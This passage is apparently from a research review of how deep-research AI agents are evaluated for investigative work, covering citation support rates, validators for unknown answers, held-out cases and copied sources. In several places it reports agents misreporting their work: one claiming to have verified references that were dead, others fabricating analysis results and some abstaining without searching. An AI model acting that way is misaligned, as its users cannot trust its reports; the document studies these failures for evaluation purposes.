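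Newer chatbots appear to invent few links. Amani and colleagues found one apparently hallucinated link among 534 from GPT-5.3-chat and six among 4,406 from Grok-4.3. These models gave ordinary answers with four to six citations on average, so the results may not apply to agents that cite a hundred pages in one report.

### Letting the model check its own links

Dead links are easy to find before anyone reads the report. Rao and colleagues released *urlhealth*, an 83-line program that classifies URLs as live, dead, likely hallucinated or unknown. They gave three models this tool and 435 of the expert questions, and let the models correct their citations over several rounds.

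The share of non-resolving links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the paper's breakdown of all the addresses the models proposed lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's as likely hallucinated and between 10% and 20% of each model's as unknown. Most of the unknown ones are probably fine. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of 600 of them in a browser, 89% were working or behind a paywall or a robot check.

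The tool helps only if the model acts on its results. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, called the tool as instructed but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, and 48 hallucinated addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction.

An agent can also pass the *urlhealth* check without improving its evidence. If the link for the warehouse payment is dead, the agent can replace it with a working page about the port. The new link would pass, but the claim about the developer would have no more support than before.

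### Pages that open but don't support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 130 research questions to 14 models with search tools, then checked the citations in the resulting reports for working links, relevance and factual support. Software split each report into sentences, matched them with their citations and tried to open the cited pages. A model then judged whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the specific facts.

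For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked. Among the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between 81% and 96% of citations were on topic, but only 39% to 77% supported the claims they were cited for. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on support. For GPT-5.4, every link worked and 94% of pages were relevant, but only 48% supported the claim. A user who clicked a few links and skimmed the pages would find almost nothing wrong with such a report.

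The judge gave a citation 1 point if the page supported the facts or was consistent with them, and 0 if the facts were "contradicted, absent, or uncertain". A true claim that cites the wrong page therefore scores 0, so these figures don't mean that half of GPT-5.4's claims were false. The score also doesn't show how many failures are contradictions, which would be the most serious kind.

The way the software matches sentences with citations may also lower the scores. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to every preceding sentence that has no citation. If an agent writes three sentences from general knowledge and then cites a page for the fourth, the first three can therefore be marked as unsupported.

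The judge's verdicts also depend on how much of each page it reads. For the relevance check, it read only the first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues give no limit for the support check. If the same limit applied, the judge would have marked facts further down a long page as absent, such as those in the last paragraph of an article about Tarn Quay, which the agent also missed. The team reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions to calibrate it, which is few compared with the 2,159 link checks for GPT-5.4 alone.

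In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls two models could make. The table shows the share of citations that supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support for claims fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, an average of 42. At every setting, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant. Onweller and colleagues conclude that models lose track of which fact came from which page when they have read too many.

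This is plausible, but the scoring may explain part of the drop. An agent that has read more pages can combine several of them in one sentence and cite them all. The judge checks the sentence against each page separately, so a sentence that two pages support only together can fail twice. A report based on two tool calls also probably contains few citations, so the starting figures are uncertain. Either way, the result is no reason to trust a report more because the agent consulted more sources.

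### Where unsupported claims come from

A claim can lack support because the agent invented it, or because the agent found it somewhere and lost the source. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases. They examined three open-source research systems in which some components search and summarise, others write notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. To trace errors to the step that introduced them, the researchers had a model judge compare each sentence a component wrote with the material that component had received.

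Components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences, depending on the system. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that summarised several documents at once made mistakes in 62% of sentences, and the one that turned those summaries into notes made mistakes in 71%.

The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of these were claims that its material didn't support. In the rest, the orchestrator had the information but left out the citation, gave an incomplete one, or relied on notes without citations. If other systems behave similarly, many of the claims that Onweller and colleagues scored 0 had a source somewhere in the agent's material, though that doesn't make them true.

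The study covered 20 tasks, and the judge's classifications matched human annotators' for 76% of 50 sentences. To improve the citations, Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it original extracts from the sources instead of rewritten notes. Together, these changes raised the share of claims with supporting citations by 5% without making the reports worse.

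The most detailed classification for outright invention is DEFT, which *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* introduced with FINDER, a test with 100 tasks and 419 checklist items. Fabricated content, one of DEFT's 14 types of failure, makes up 19% of all failures. This figure doesn't show what fraction of a report's claims are invented.

The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes an agent that stated an investment fund had earned exactly 30.2% a year over 20 years, a number that isn't public. Another agent listed 24 references and claimed to have verified all of them, although several links were dead and others led to reviews rather than the original research. Agents that couldn't access a database they had planned to analyse made up results instead.

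### Accurate citations for one side of the story

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, measured how well a report uses the sources it lists. They divided each answer into statements and recorded which sources each statement cited. A model judge then checked every statement against every source, including those it didn't cite. This gives two scores:

citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations

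citation thoroughness = citations whose source supports the statement / all pairs of a statement and a source that supports it

In one example, four of an answer's seven citations are correct, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The sources support the answer's statements in ten places, so its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

In an August 2025 test of commercial systems on 303 questions, citation accuracy was 79% for OpenAI's deep research agent, 72% for You.com's, 62% for Microsoft's Copilot and 58% for Perplexity's. For Google's agent, the paper reports 50.3% in its results table but 40.3% in its text, so the lower end of the published 40–80% range is uncertain.

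For 168 of the questions, which concerned public controversies, Venkit and colleagues also checked whether the answer was one-sided. Many of these questions assumed a view, for example by asking why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for the assumed view and one against it. Between 55% and 95% of the deep research agents' answers failed even this lenient test. OpenAI's agent, which had the most accurate citations, also had the lowest rate of one-sided answers, at 55%. When Venkit and colleagues asked it about the same controversy from opposite sides, it agreed each time with the view the question assumed.

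The compliance officer could cause the same problem by asking why the developer is hiding control of Tarn Quay. The agent might return a report that leaves out the developer's denial and the evidence of a sale but still gets a perfect score on a citation check, because every citation supports its sentence.

### Why published rates disagree

Published rates of citation support range from under 40% to about 90%. The studies used different models, but they also measured different things.

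| Study | What it tested | What it counted | Rate of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Four commercial agents, 2025 | Statements with a web address | 78–90% |
| *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* | OpenAI's o3 agent | The same, on different tasks | 66% |
| Venkit and colleagues | Five commercial agents, August 2025 | Citations to pages the software could read | 40 or 50% to 79% |
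| Onweller and colleagues | 11 models from large companies | Each citation, applied also to earlier uncited sentences | 39–77% |
| Amani and colleagues | Chatbots with web search | All claims, by whether the citation right after them supports them | 30–46% |

The largest differences in citation scores come from whether evaluators count uncited statements. An agent that cites only its safest sentences scores well if uncited statements are left out, and badly if every claim counts. In *DeepTRACE*, 58% of Perplexity's citations were accurate, but 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support from any source it listed. Perplexity gave only about one citation for every five statements, so the 58% describes a small part of the report.

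Judges also apply different standards. *DEEPRUBRIC* tells the judge to accept a citation if the source supports "some key points" of the statement. An article confirming that the warehouse was sold would then pass as a source for the claim that the developer paid for it. Onweller and colleagues instead required the page to support the specific facts.

Some apparent failures come from pages that the evaluator's software couldn't read. In October 2026, Zhang downloaded 7,293 pages with a simple program of the kind that many evaluators use. Of the pages that returned the success code "200 OK", 20.9% contained only a robot check, an empty frame or an error message. A judge that receives such a page will find no support for the claim, even if a person with a browser would.

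Zhang then checked whether the live versions of sources that had supported claims in 2023 still supported them. When he counted every page that returned "200 OK" as readable, 21.9% of the sources seemed to no longer support their claims. After he removed the unusable pages, the figure was 5.8%. Unusable pages probably distorted Onweller and colleagues' results less, because their software could run the scripts that many pages need to display their text. Venkit and colleagues excluded the roughly 15% of pages that their software couldn't open, which avoids wrongly counting those citations as failures but leaves them unchecked.

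Finally, the judges make mistakes. In *DeepTRACE*, the judge's decisions had a correlation of 0.62 with people's decisions on 100 checks, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In the later conference version, Venkit and colleagues advise treating *DeepTRACE*'s results as descriptive and not as ground truth. Small differences between two agents in such a study therefore mean little, but a gap as large as the one between 39% and 77%, which one team measured with one method, is harder to attribute to judging errors.

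None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models that Onweller, Amani and their colleagues tested came out in the spring of that year. By then, chatbots had mostly stopped inventing links, but the sources they cited still gave weak support for specific facts.

### From one claim to a whole report

Even a low error rate per claim produces many reports with errors. Suppose a report makes 40 claims, each of which is right with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent. The probability that all 40 are right is

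0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

If a report makes 40 claims and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the report will contain two errors on average and has about a 13% chance of containing none. For half of such reports to be free of error, each claim would need a 98.3% chance of being right, and for 95% of them to be, 99.87%.

The same calculation applies to citations. The best rate of support that Onweller and colleagues measured was 77%. At that rate, about one in 35,000 reports with 40 citations would have every citation support its claim.

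Real errors aren't independent. If the agent picks the wrong owner early, its claims about that person's motives, payments and other companies may all be wrong. More reports would then be free of error than the calculation suggests, but the bad ones would contain many more mistakes. In the extreme case, 95% of reports would be entirely right and 5% entirely wrong, with the same average of two errors per report.

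Spot checks are a weak remedy. If 2 of the 40 claims are wrong and the compliance officer checks 10 at random, there is a 56% chance of missing both. It is better to start with the claims the conclusion depends on. If the case against the developer rests on three claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, there is an 86% chance that all three are right. The officer can read those three sources in full, including the last paragraph of the news article.

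## Test methods that stand in for unknown answers

A compliance officer can check every citation in the report on Tarn Quay and not know whether the developer controls the company. Nobody can score that answer today, so evaluators score the agent on something else and assume that the result also applies to questions like this one. They can plant invented facts in an artificial record, grade how the agent works on unsolved questions, wait for events to settle a question, run the agent several times to see whether its answers agree, or test it on cases that people have already solved.

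Agents that investigate people and organisations have no standard test of any of these kinds. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* covers 74 studies and reports no open benchmark that research groups share. Groups devised their own measures, which other groups didn't adopt. The only measured rate of invented content in the survey, 4%, comes from a test on private documents, under favourable conditions that nobody else can reproduce.

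### Planted facts in an artificial record

Ben Avraham and colleagues planted errors in finished reports to test graders. An evaluator can also plant facts in the record the agent investigates. The evaluator then knows everything there is to find, the answer can't already be on the web, and a wrong accusation harms nobody.

*Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs in OSINT Investigations*, a 2026 conference paper by Baloyi, Siphambili and colleagues, tested eight models on an invented organisation called the CtrlZ Society. The researchers wrote social media posts, a Reddit thread, a code repository, a news article and a few other documents about it, and gave them all to the models. The models had to separate facts from inferences and link each claim to a source. The researchers then sent eight more prompts, some pushing towards conclusions the documents didn't support.

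All eight models rejected a link to foreign intelligence services, for which the record had no evidence. They also mostly resisted the suggestion that analysts saw the group as extremist. But when the researchers asked for an intelligence-style summary asserting that the group was a credible and imminent threat, several models wrote one (four according to the paper's text, five according to its table). Many models had also suggested, without pressure, that the group might be in Iceland, because the company that registered its web address is based there. They did not concede that this could be wrong until the researchers asked about possible mistakes.

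A model that writes a threat summary on request has followed an instruction, not reached a false conclusion by itself. The result still matters, because someone who receives only the summary can't tell that the requester dictated its conclusion. If the compliance officer asks for "a summary of why the developer is a money-laundering risk", the same kind of summary may end up in the bank's file.

The models in this test are now old (one was Claude 3), and they didn't have to search. The researchers rated most results as high, medium or low, so the study gives no error rates. Artificial records, like errors planted in reports, contain only the traps their designers anticipated, so they may leave out problems that occur in a real company register, such as namesakes, missing years and clerical mistakes.

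Evaluators could make such records harder by planting false documents among the true ones. The open-source intelligence survey found that nobody had tested agents this way, although false material is common in practice. One study in the survey measured 9% misinformation in 1.96 million tweets from 48 communities of open-source investigators. In another, ten professional threat hunters judged machine-written fake reports to be true about as often as authentic ones.

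### Unsolved questions, scored on conduct

Another approach is to give the agent unanswered questions and grade how it handles them. For *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) collected 12,553 unsolved biomedical questions from research papers, trial registries and the published priorities of health bodies. Agents get ten tools for searching biomedical databases and up to ten rounds to use them.

Jeong had no correct answers to compare with, so a model wrote a checklist of five to eight points for each question, which Jeong fixed before any grading. One question is whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Its checklist requires a good answer to mention a particular protein as the likely target, acknowledge that no such treatment has entered an Alzheimer's trial, and avoid claiming that one works. Fixing the checklist raised the correlation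 between different model judges' scores from 0.35 to 0.82. Jeong has not yet compared the judges with medical experts.

Jeong also checked the 4,863 citations that three openly available models produced. Only 0.7% didn't lead to a real record, but 15.9% of the 4,649 real ones led to a paper that didn't support the claim. One model reported that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective, which was roughly correct, and cited an eye-disease study that never mentions vaccines. Onweller and colleagues found the same pattern on the open web.

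The 15.9% rate depends on the judge. A second judge from another company put it at 10.6%, and a small group of people without medical expertise flagged even fewer citations. But the main judge found full support for only 37% of the real citations and partial support for 47%, so requiring full support would give a much higher failure rate.

The agents' search logs showed that two models often used no tools, which would not have been clear from their answers alone. On a harder set of 525 questions, GLM-5.1 used no tools in 65% of its answers and DeepSeek-V4 used none in 62%. In those cases, they declined to answer or wrote from memory. Qwen3.6 used no tools in only 22%.

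Evaluators who want to reward abstention have to check what the agent did before it abstained. A report that the evidence on Tarn Quay is too weak to name anyone is useful only if the agent has searched the registers and the press, and an agent that hasn't searched can write the same report.

Tools also made little difference to the scores. On the 657 questions that all three models had originally failed, GLM-5.1 solved 26.6% with tools and 30.8% without. On a harder subset, GPT-5.5 solved 59.6% with tools and 55.6% without. Both gaps are within the margin of error. A question counted as solved if the answer earned at least half of the checklist's points, so a well-informed and suitably cautious answer from memory can pass. An agent can't investigate Tarn Quay from memory, because its model's training data contains nothing about the company.

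### Validators for answers that nobody knows

Conduct scores don't measure whether an answer is right. A *validator* is a procedure that judges a candidate answer without access to the true one. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built validators for 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They started with about three million unanswered questions and kept those that were at least two years old, had many views and votes, and had no answers at all. Models and then people removed questions that were vague, easy or impossible to settle objectively.

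The main validator applies three checks in turn:

1. A model reads only the answer and works out what question it would fit. If this differs from the real question, the answer fails.
2. The model looks for factual and logical errors.
3. The model judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

Nie and colleagues' method repeats each check three times and rejects an answer if any verdict is negative. They thought the method could work because models are often better at judging answers than at finding them. OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered about 20% of a set of very hard questions but correctly judged 65% of other models' answers.

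To test the validators against known answers, the team took 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions written by experts, and hid the answers from the validators. Precision and recall in the table refer to the answers that each validator approved.

| Validator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a simple prompt | 13% | 91% |
| o3, third check only, once | 22% | 50% |
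| o3, third check only, five times, all positive | 26% | 14% |
| o3, all three checks, three times each | 31% | 34% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all three checks, both must approve | 40% | 25% |

These percentages imply that about 65 of the 500 candidate answers were correct, or 13%. Claude's approvals were therefore about as reliable as picking answers at random. The best validator approved 40 answers, of which 16 were right. It gave the correct verdict in 85.4% of cases, less than the 87% a validator would have scored by rejecting everything.

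Making a validator stricter didn't reliably help. When o3 repeated each check five times instead of three, precision and recall both fell. Validators were also unreliable for ranking models, because each of four models came first under at least one of the six validators the team compared.

The three-check validator approved at least one answer to 144 of the unsolved questions. People could check 91 of these and accepted 10 (11%). Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the validator had missed.

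Precision was thus 31% on the known questions and 11% on the unsolved ones, but the validator may have been no worse at judging the unsolved ones. On the known questions, it approved about 34% of correct answers and 11% of wrong ones. At these rates, if 130 of 1,000 candidate answers are correct, it approves about 45 correct answers and 99 wrong ones, for a precision of 31%. If only 40 are correct, it approves about 14 correct answers and 109 wrong ones, for a precision of 11%. Unsolved questions are harder, so fewer candidate answers are correct, and a smaller share of the answers the same validator approves are correct.

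Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, tried to get around this for research mathematics by testing what a solution is good for. They give a model the problem and one candidate solution, then ask it to solve related problems whose answers they know. The candidate's score is

*U* = correct answers to the related problems / all attempts at them

One problem asks for a numerical property of a particular algebraic structure. The correct answer is 11,504, but a plausible wrong solution counts the wrong kind of object and gets 170. A model that copies the wrong method will probably also fail the related problem, which asks for the same property of a different structure.

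Each original problem had one solution by an expert and nine by models, of which four were right and five wrong. When the open model GPT-OSS-120B judged the solutions directly, its top choice was correct 67.2% of the time, compared with 76.3% with the new score. On easier, competition-level problems, the new score did worse than direct judging. A smaller model's top choice was right 85.6% of the time with the score and 93.5% when it judged directly, probably because it could solve the related problems whatever solution it had read. Son and colleagues haven't tested the method on problems that nobody has solved.

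This method would be hard to use on Tarn Quay, because knowing who controls one shell company doesn't show how to find the owner of another. A looser method is to work out what else should be true if the developer is in control. For example, the developer might have guaranteed the warehouse loan. But a developer who had sold the company to a relative could also have stayed on as guarantor, so a consequence is only informative if the rival explanations don't predict it too.

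### Questions that events will settle

Evaluators can also record an agent's answer now and score it when a court rules or a document leaks. The agent can't look up an answer that nobody has published yet. Nie and colleagues do something similar on a public site that shows each question with the models' answers and people's reviews, and they check whether anyone has since solved the question.

The main drawback is that a dispute over a company can take years to settle, by which time nobody uses the agent that gave the answer. The questions that get settled are also unrepresentative. Prosecutors tend to bring cases with strong evidence, so an agent's record on court rulings may look better than its record on all the companies it investigated. Evaluators also have to check that a question is still open when they ask it. Jeong looked for later evidence on the 657 hardest questions and found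 none resolved, but the search would have missed an answer that appeared only in a clinical guideline.

For a few questions, anyone can check a proposed answer exactly and without waiting. One such question is where the US elliptic-curve seeds came from. These seeds are numbers from which the designers of a cryptographic standard derived the curves that now protect much of the web. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency had supplied them without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000. The best available story was that an agency employee had made them from a joking English phrase and later forgotten the phrase.

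*Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the phrase. The model solved it in under half an hour. The seeds came from `drand48`, an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998.

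Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer, wrote a separate program to check it (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The program starts the generator at a given second, takes its output 20 bytes at a time and tries each piece as a seed. When the generator starts at 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd piece is the published seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves.

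A coincidence is practically impossible. Two years have about 63 million seconds, so even with 10,000 pieces for each second, a search would cover fewer than 10¹² of the roughly 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. The chance of hitting a given seed by accident is therefore below one in 10³⁶. The check also shows that the procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as the agency published. Valsorda found no good reason why the agency skipped the others.

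An evaluator who based a rubric on the best available account would probably have required the joking phrase and taken points off the correct answer.

Questions about people rarely allow a check like this. The seeds follow from the clock time by a fixed procedure, so a wrong time gives the wrong numbers, but the entries in the company register would be the same whether Tarn Quay's real owner was the developer, a relative or a lender. There are also only a few plausible candidates, so evidence that fits one of them is less surprising than a matching 160-bit number. The people who could confirm the answer may also have good reasons to lie. There are exceptions, such as an account holder who proves ownership by signing a message with a private key, but these usually need the person's cooperation.

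### Agreement across repeated runs

Running the same agent ten times and comparing the answers is inexpensive and requires no knowledge of the subject. If the runs name different people, at least some of the answers are wrong. A name that comes up every time may still be wrong.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistent models are on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, without search or other tools.

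The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four variants right in four runs each, 16 answers in total. The same five models averaged 85.8%.

If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The real figure is higher because models repeatedly get the same questions wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs. Trying again almost never corrected the mistakes of GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, which was right 97.8% of the time on one try and had a 97.9% chance of at least one right answer in four tries.

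Different models also fail on the same questions. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three variants together produced 11. Comparing an answer with one from another company's model is therefore a weaker check than it seems. Some of these errors have an obvious common cause. In 8% of wrong answers, the model either gave the solution to a well-known puzzle without noticing that the question changed a detail, or accepted a false premise.

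Kelly and colleagues mark each answer right or wrong, so their figures don't show how often the repeated wrong answers were identical. About three-quarters of the errors involved images, which play little part in company research. The study is evidence that mistakes persist across runs, but it doesn't measure how often research agents make such mistakes.

In an investigation, the runs have even more in common, because they search the same web. In a hypothetical set of 100 shell companies, the record is clear for 70, and all ten runs name the right person. For another 20, a prominent but outdated article leads all ten runs to the same wrong person. For the last 10, the runs disagree. The runs are therefore unanimous about 90 companies, and 70 of those 90 answers (78%) are right. A thousand runs would give the same 78%, since every run would read the same article.

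The UQ results show the same limit. Requiring o3 to approve an answer five times instead of once raised precision only from 22% to 26% and lowered recall from 50% to 14%.

### Cases that people have already solved

The most direct substitute is a *held-out case*, whose answer the evaluator knows and hides from the agent. The bank could collect shell companies whose owners have been revealed in court and ask the agent who owns each one. AMLBench does this with money-laundering cases, and tests of whether agents can identify anonymous writers use accounts whose owners the evaluator knows. But a good score on such cases doesn't guarantee good performance on companies like Tarn Quay, for three reasons.

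The agent may already have the answer, either because the court's ruling was in the model's training data or because a search finds it. Blocking the ruling isn't enough, because years of later articles may call the owner "the convicted launderer behind the company". Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private to prevent leaks. It is harder to keep the answer to a real case private, because the evaluator usually learned it from something already published.

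The cases may also be easier than the real work, especially if the evaluator simplifies them to make scoring possible. The open-source intelligence survey contrasts two cybersecurity tests. On 2,000 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored 91%, and 30 human experts averaged 72%. The other test follows the work of real analysts, who sort hundreds of articles, search further and write a report. No model did this well enough to satisfy the analysts.

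The third reason applies even if nothing leaks and the task is realistic. Solved cases tend to be the ones with enough evidence to solve them. Investigators found those owners because somebody left a document, fell out with a partner or made a mistake. Unsolved cases more often lack such evidence, and when they do, the right response is to name nobody.

Suppose the public record is good enough to identify the owner in 80% of solved cases but only 20% of unsolved ones. When it is good enough, the agent names the right person 90% of the time and the wrong person 10%. When it isn't, the agent names a wrong person half the time and otherwise abstains.

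| Result per 100 companies | Solved cases | Unsolved cases |
|---|---|---|
| Record sufficient, right name | 72 | 18 |
| Record sufficient, wrong name | 8 | 2 |
| Record insufficient, wrong name | 10 | 40 |
| Record insufficient, no name | 10 | 40 |
| **Precision** | **80%** | **30%** |

The agent behaves the same way in both columns, but the bank would measure 80% precision in the test and then get 30% in use, with no sign that anything had changed. The shares in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, because finding them would mean solving the unsolved cases. But the bank can measure the agent's behavior separately on cases with sufficient and insufficient records, then apply those rates to whatever mix of cases it expects.

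### A test for the shell-company agent

A bank could combine these methods to find out how far to trust its agent on companies like Tarn Quay. It would start with 300 companies whose owners became public only after the agent's model finished training. For each company, it would save the registers, news and filings from before the disclosure and let the agent search only this archive. It would also replace the names of people and companies throughout the archive with invented ones, so that the agent can't rely on memory and no false accusation names a real person. An agent that can search only the live web couldn't take this part of the test.

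The bank then needs two versions of each company's archive. The full version contains enough evidence to identify the owner. Two experienced investigators who don't know the answer confirm this, and the bank drops any company whose owner they can't identify. For the reduced version, the bank removes the decisive documents and leaves the misleading ones, such as an old article that names a previous owner. Nobody could responsibly name an owner from this version, so any name counts against the agent. If the agent names the real owner, the bank should check whether the answer leaked.

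The reduced version needs many companies because the bank is looking for a rare and harmful error. If the agent accuses nobody in 100 cases, its true rate of false accusation could still be as high as 3%. An agent with that rate would make no false accusations in 100 cases about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 300 cases, the limit falls to 1%.

The bank would run every case five times and word the question differently each time, including one leading version such as "Why is the developer hiding control of this company?" This would give 1,500 reports on 300 companies, but the 1% limit would still be based on 300 cases because runs on the same company share their mistakes. When all five runs name the same wrong person, the bank can repeat the case with one document removed at a time to find which source caused the error.

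The bank should keep the counts of right names and missed owners from the full archives separate from the count of names given without enough evidence in the reduced ones. To estimate precision in real use, it also needs to know what share of its own cases have sufficient records. Two investigators could estimate this share by reviewing a random sample of 50 recent cases. Their judgement will be imperfect, so the bank should calculate precision for a range of shares and check whether the agent is still acceptable at the low end.

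Finally, the agent would investigate some of the bank's current cases on the live web, including Tarn Quay. Reviewers would check the decisive citations and read the search logs to see whether the agent had really searched before each abstention. The bank would record each name the agent gave, with the date and the agent's stated confidence. It would keep the reports private and score the names only if a ruling, a leak or a new filing settles who was in control.

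## Corroboration and sources that copy one another

Ten runs of an agent can agree on the wrong owner because they all read the same outdated article. Sources can also agree because they copied the same story. Suppose a trade magazine, a business blog and a regional newspaper repeat the local news site's story that the developer is behind Tarn Quay. An agent that finds the four pages may write that "multiple sources" name the developer, and all four citations will pass a check because each page does name the developer. But only the local site did any reporting, so if its story was wrong, the other three are wrong too.

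*Corroboration* is support for a claim from a source that doesn't depend on the first. The three later articles provide none.

### What makes sources independent

Two sources are independent if, once you know whether a claim is true, reading one doesn't help you predict what the other contains. Two witnesses who each saw the developer sign the purchase contract will probably agree, but only because they saw the same event. A reprint is not independent of the original article, because it repeats the article's claims even when they are false.

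*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper on how AI agents keep track of evidence, gives a rule that a program can apply to decide whether two sources are independent. The program traces the claim in each source back to the documents that didn't take it from another document, which are the source's roots. Two sources count as independent only if each has at least one acceptable root and they share no roots. A page whose origin nobody can establish therefore doesn't corroborate anything.

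There can be more or fewer roots than pages. The four articles about Tarn Quay have one root, while a single article that draws on a leaked contract and an interview with a former accountant may have two. The rule can also miss a connection. If two reporters separately interviewed the same misinformed estate agent and neither named the agent, their articles would appear to have different roots.

### One source, three sources and three copies

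Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the claim that the developer controls Tarn Quay starts at odds of 1 to 99, and the local news site is ten times as likely to name the developer if the claim is true as if it is false.

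| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One source | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| Two independent sources | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| Three independent sources | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |
| Three copies of one source | 10 to 99 | 9% |

A blog that copies local news is just as likely to repeat a published article whether it is true or false, so the copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. An agent that mistakes the three copies for independent sources would be 91% sure of a claim that has a 9% chance of being true.

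Many sources are partly dependent, such as a reporter who starts from the local article and then makes a few calls. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes a discount for such cases, from a paper by Wu. Each of *m* related sources counts as only a fraction of a source:

fraction = 1 / [1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)]

Here *ρ* runs from 0 for independent sources to 1 for pure copies. With *ρ* = 0.5, three sources count as 1.5 independent ones, which raises the probability to about 24%. Such sources never count as more than two independent ones, however many the agent finds, so the probability never exceeds about 50%. The formula is an approximation, and it requires an estimate of *ρ*.

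### How often agents count copies

Copies are common in ordinary news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The real share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection and left out the matches for many copied articles. Of 150 matched pairs, 52 were the same news-agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

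Agents sometimes cite copies of one source as if they were separate sources. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several pages that traced back to the same original source, and in another 12.5% it ignored a conflict between its sources. All 256 answers had already passed a correctness check, so a test that scores only the final answer would miss these problems.

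*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether models notice that sources share an origin. It uses 100 sets of five pages about invented places, people and records. In each set, four pages repeat a claim from the fifth, a weak source such as an anonymous forum guess. Seven of the twelve models presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of the sets. Among the six worst models, 79% of these answers cited agreement among multiple sources.

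The other five models did so in at most 5% of the sets, but two of them may only have noticed that the fifth page sounded unreliable. In a second experiment, Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and varied only which pages cited which. GPT-5.5 called the claim established in 4 of 100 cases when the pages had one shared origin and in 93 when they had two separate origins. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had done almost perfectly on the first test, called it established in 68 and 75 cases, respectively. Only three of the twelve models changed their answers decisively because of the citations alone, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer Google model tested separately. The experiments date from the summer of 2026 and don't include the strongest models available at the end of the year.

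### A fictional website for a real company

In July 2026 Justin Elliott, a reporter at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, described how search results had seemed to confirm the existence of a business that apparently didn't exist. Elliott and colleagues had spent weeks investigating the chief executive of a Texas refinery startup, and had concluded from lawsuits, property records and company filings that the executive was struggling to fund a single project. Shortly before publication, they looked up another company the executive had incorporated, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. Its website advertised more than 850 employees and storage for 28 million barrels of oil at six sites around the world.

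Google's AI Overview, the machine-written answer that appears above search results, repeated the website's account. When Elliott searched for an award that the website claimed the company had won, the Overview listed the company among recent winners. An agent could have cited the website and both answers as three agreeing sources, although all three apparently had the same origin.

The reporters found no trace of the executives, so they kept checking.

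| Check | What the reporters found | Could a web research agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the executives' names | Nothing about them | Yes |
| Open their LinkedIn links | Dead links | Partly, since a site that blocks robots can look the same |
| Search for the Texas phone numbers | The same numbers listed for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctors' office | Yes |
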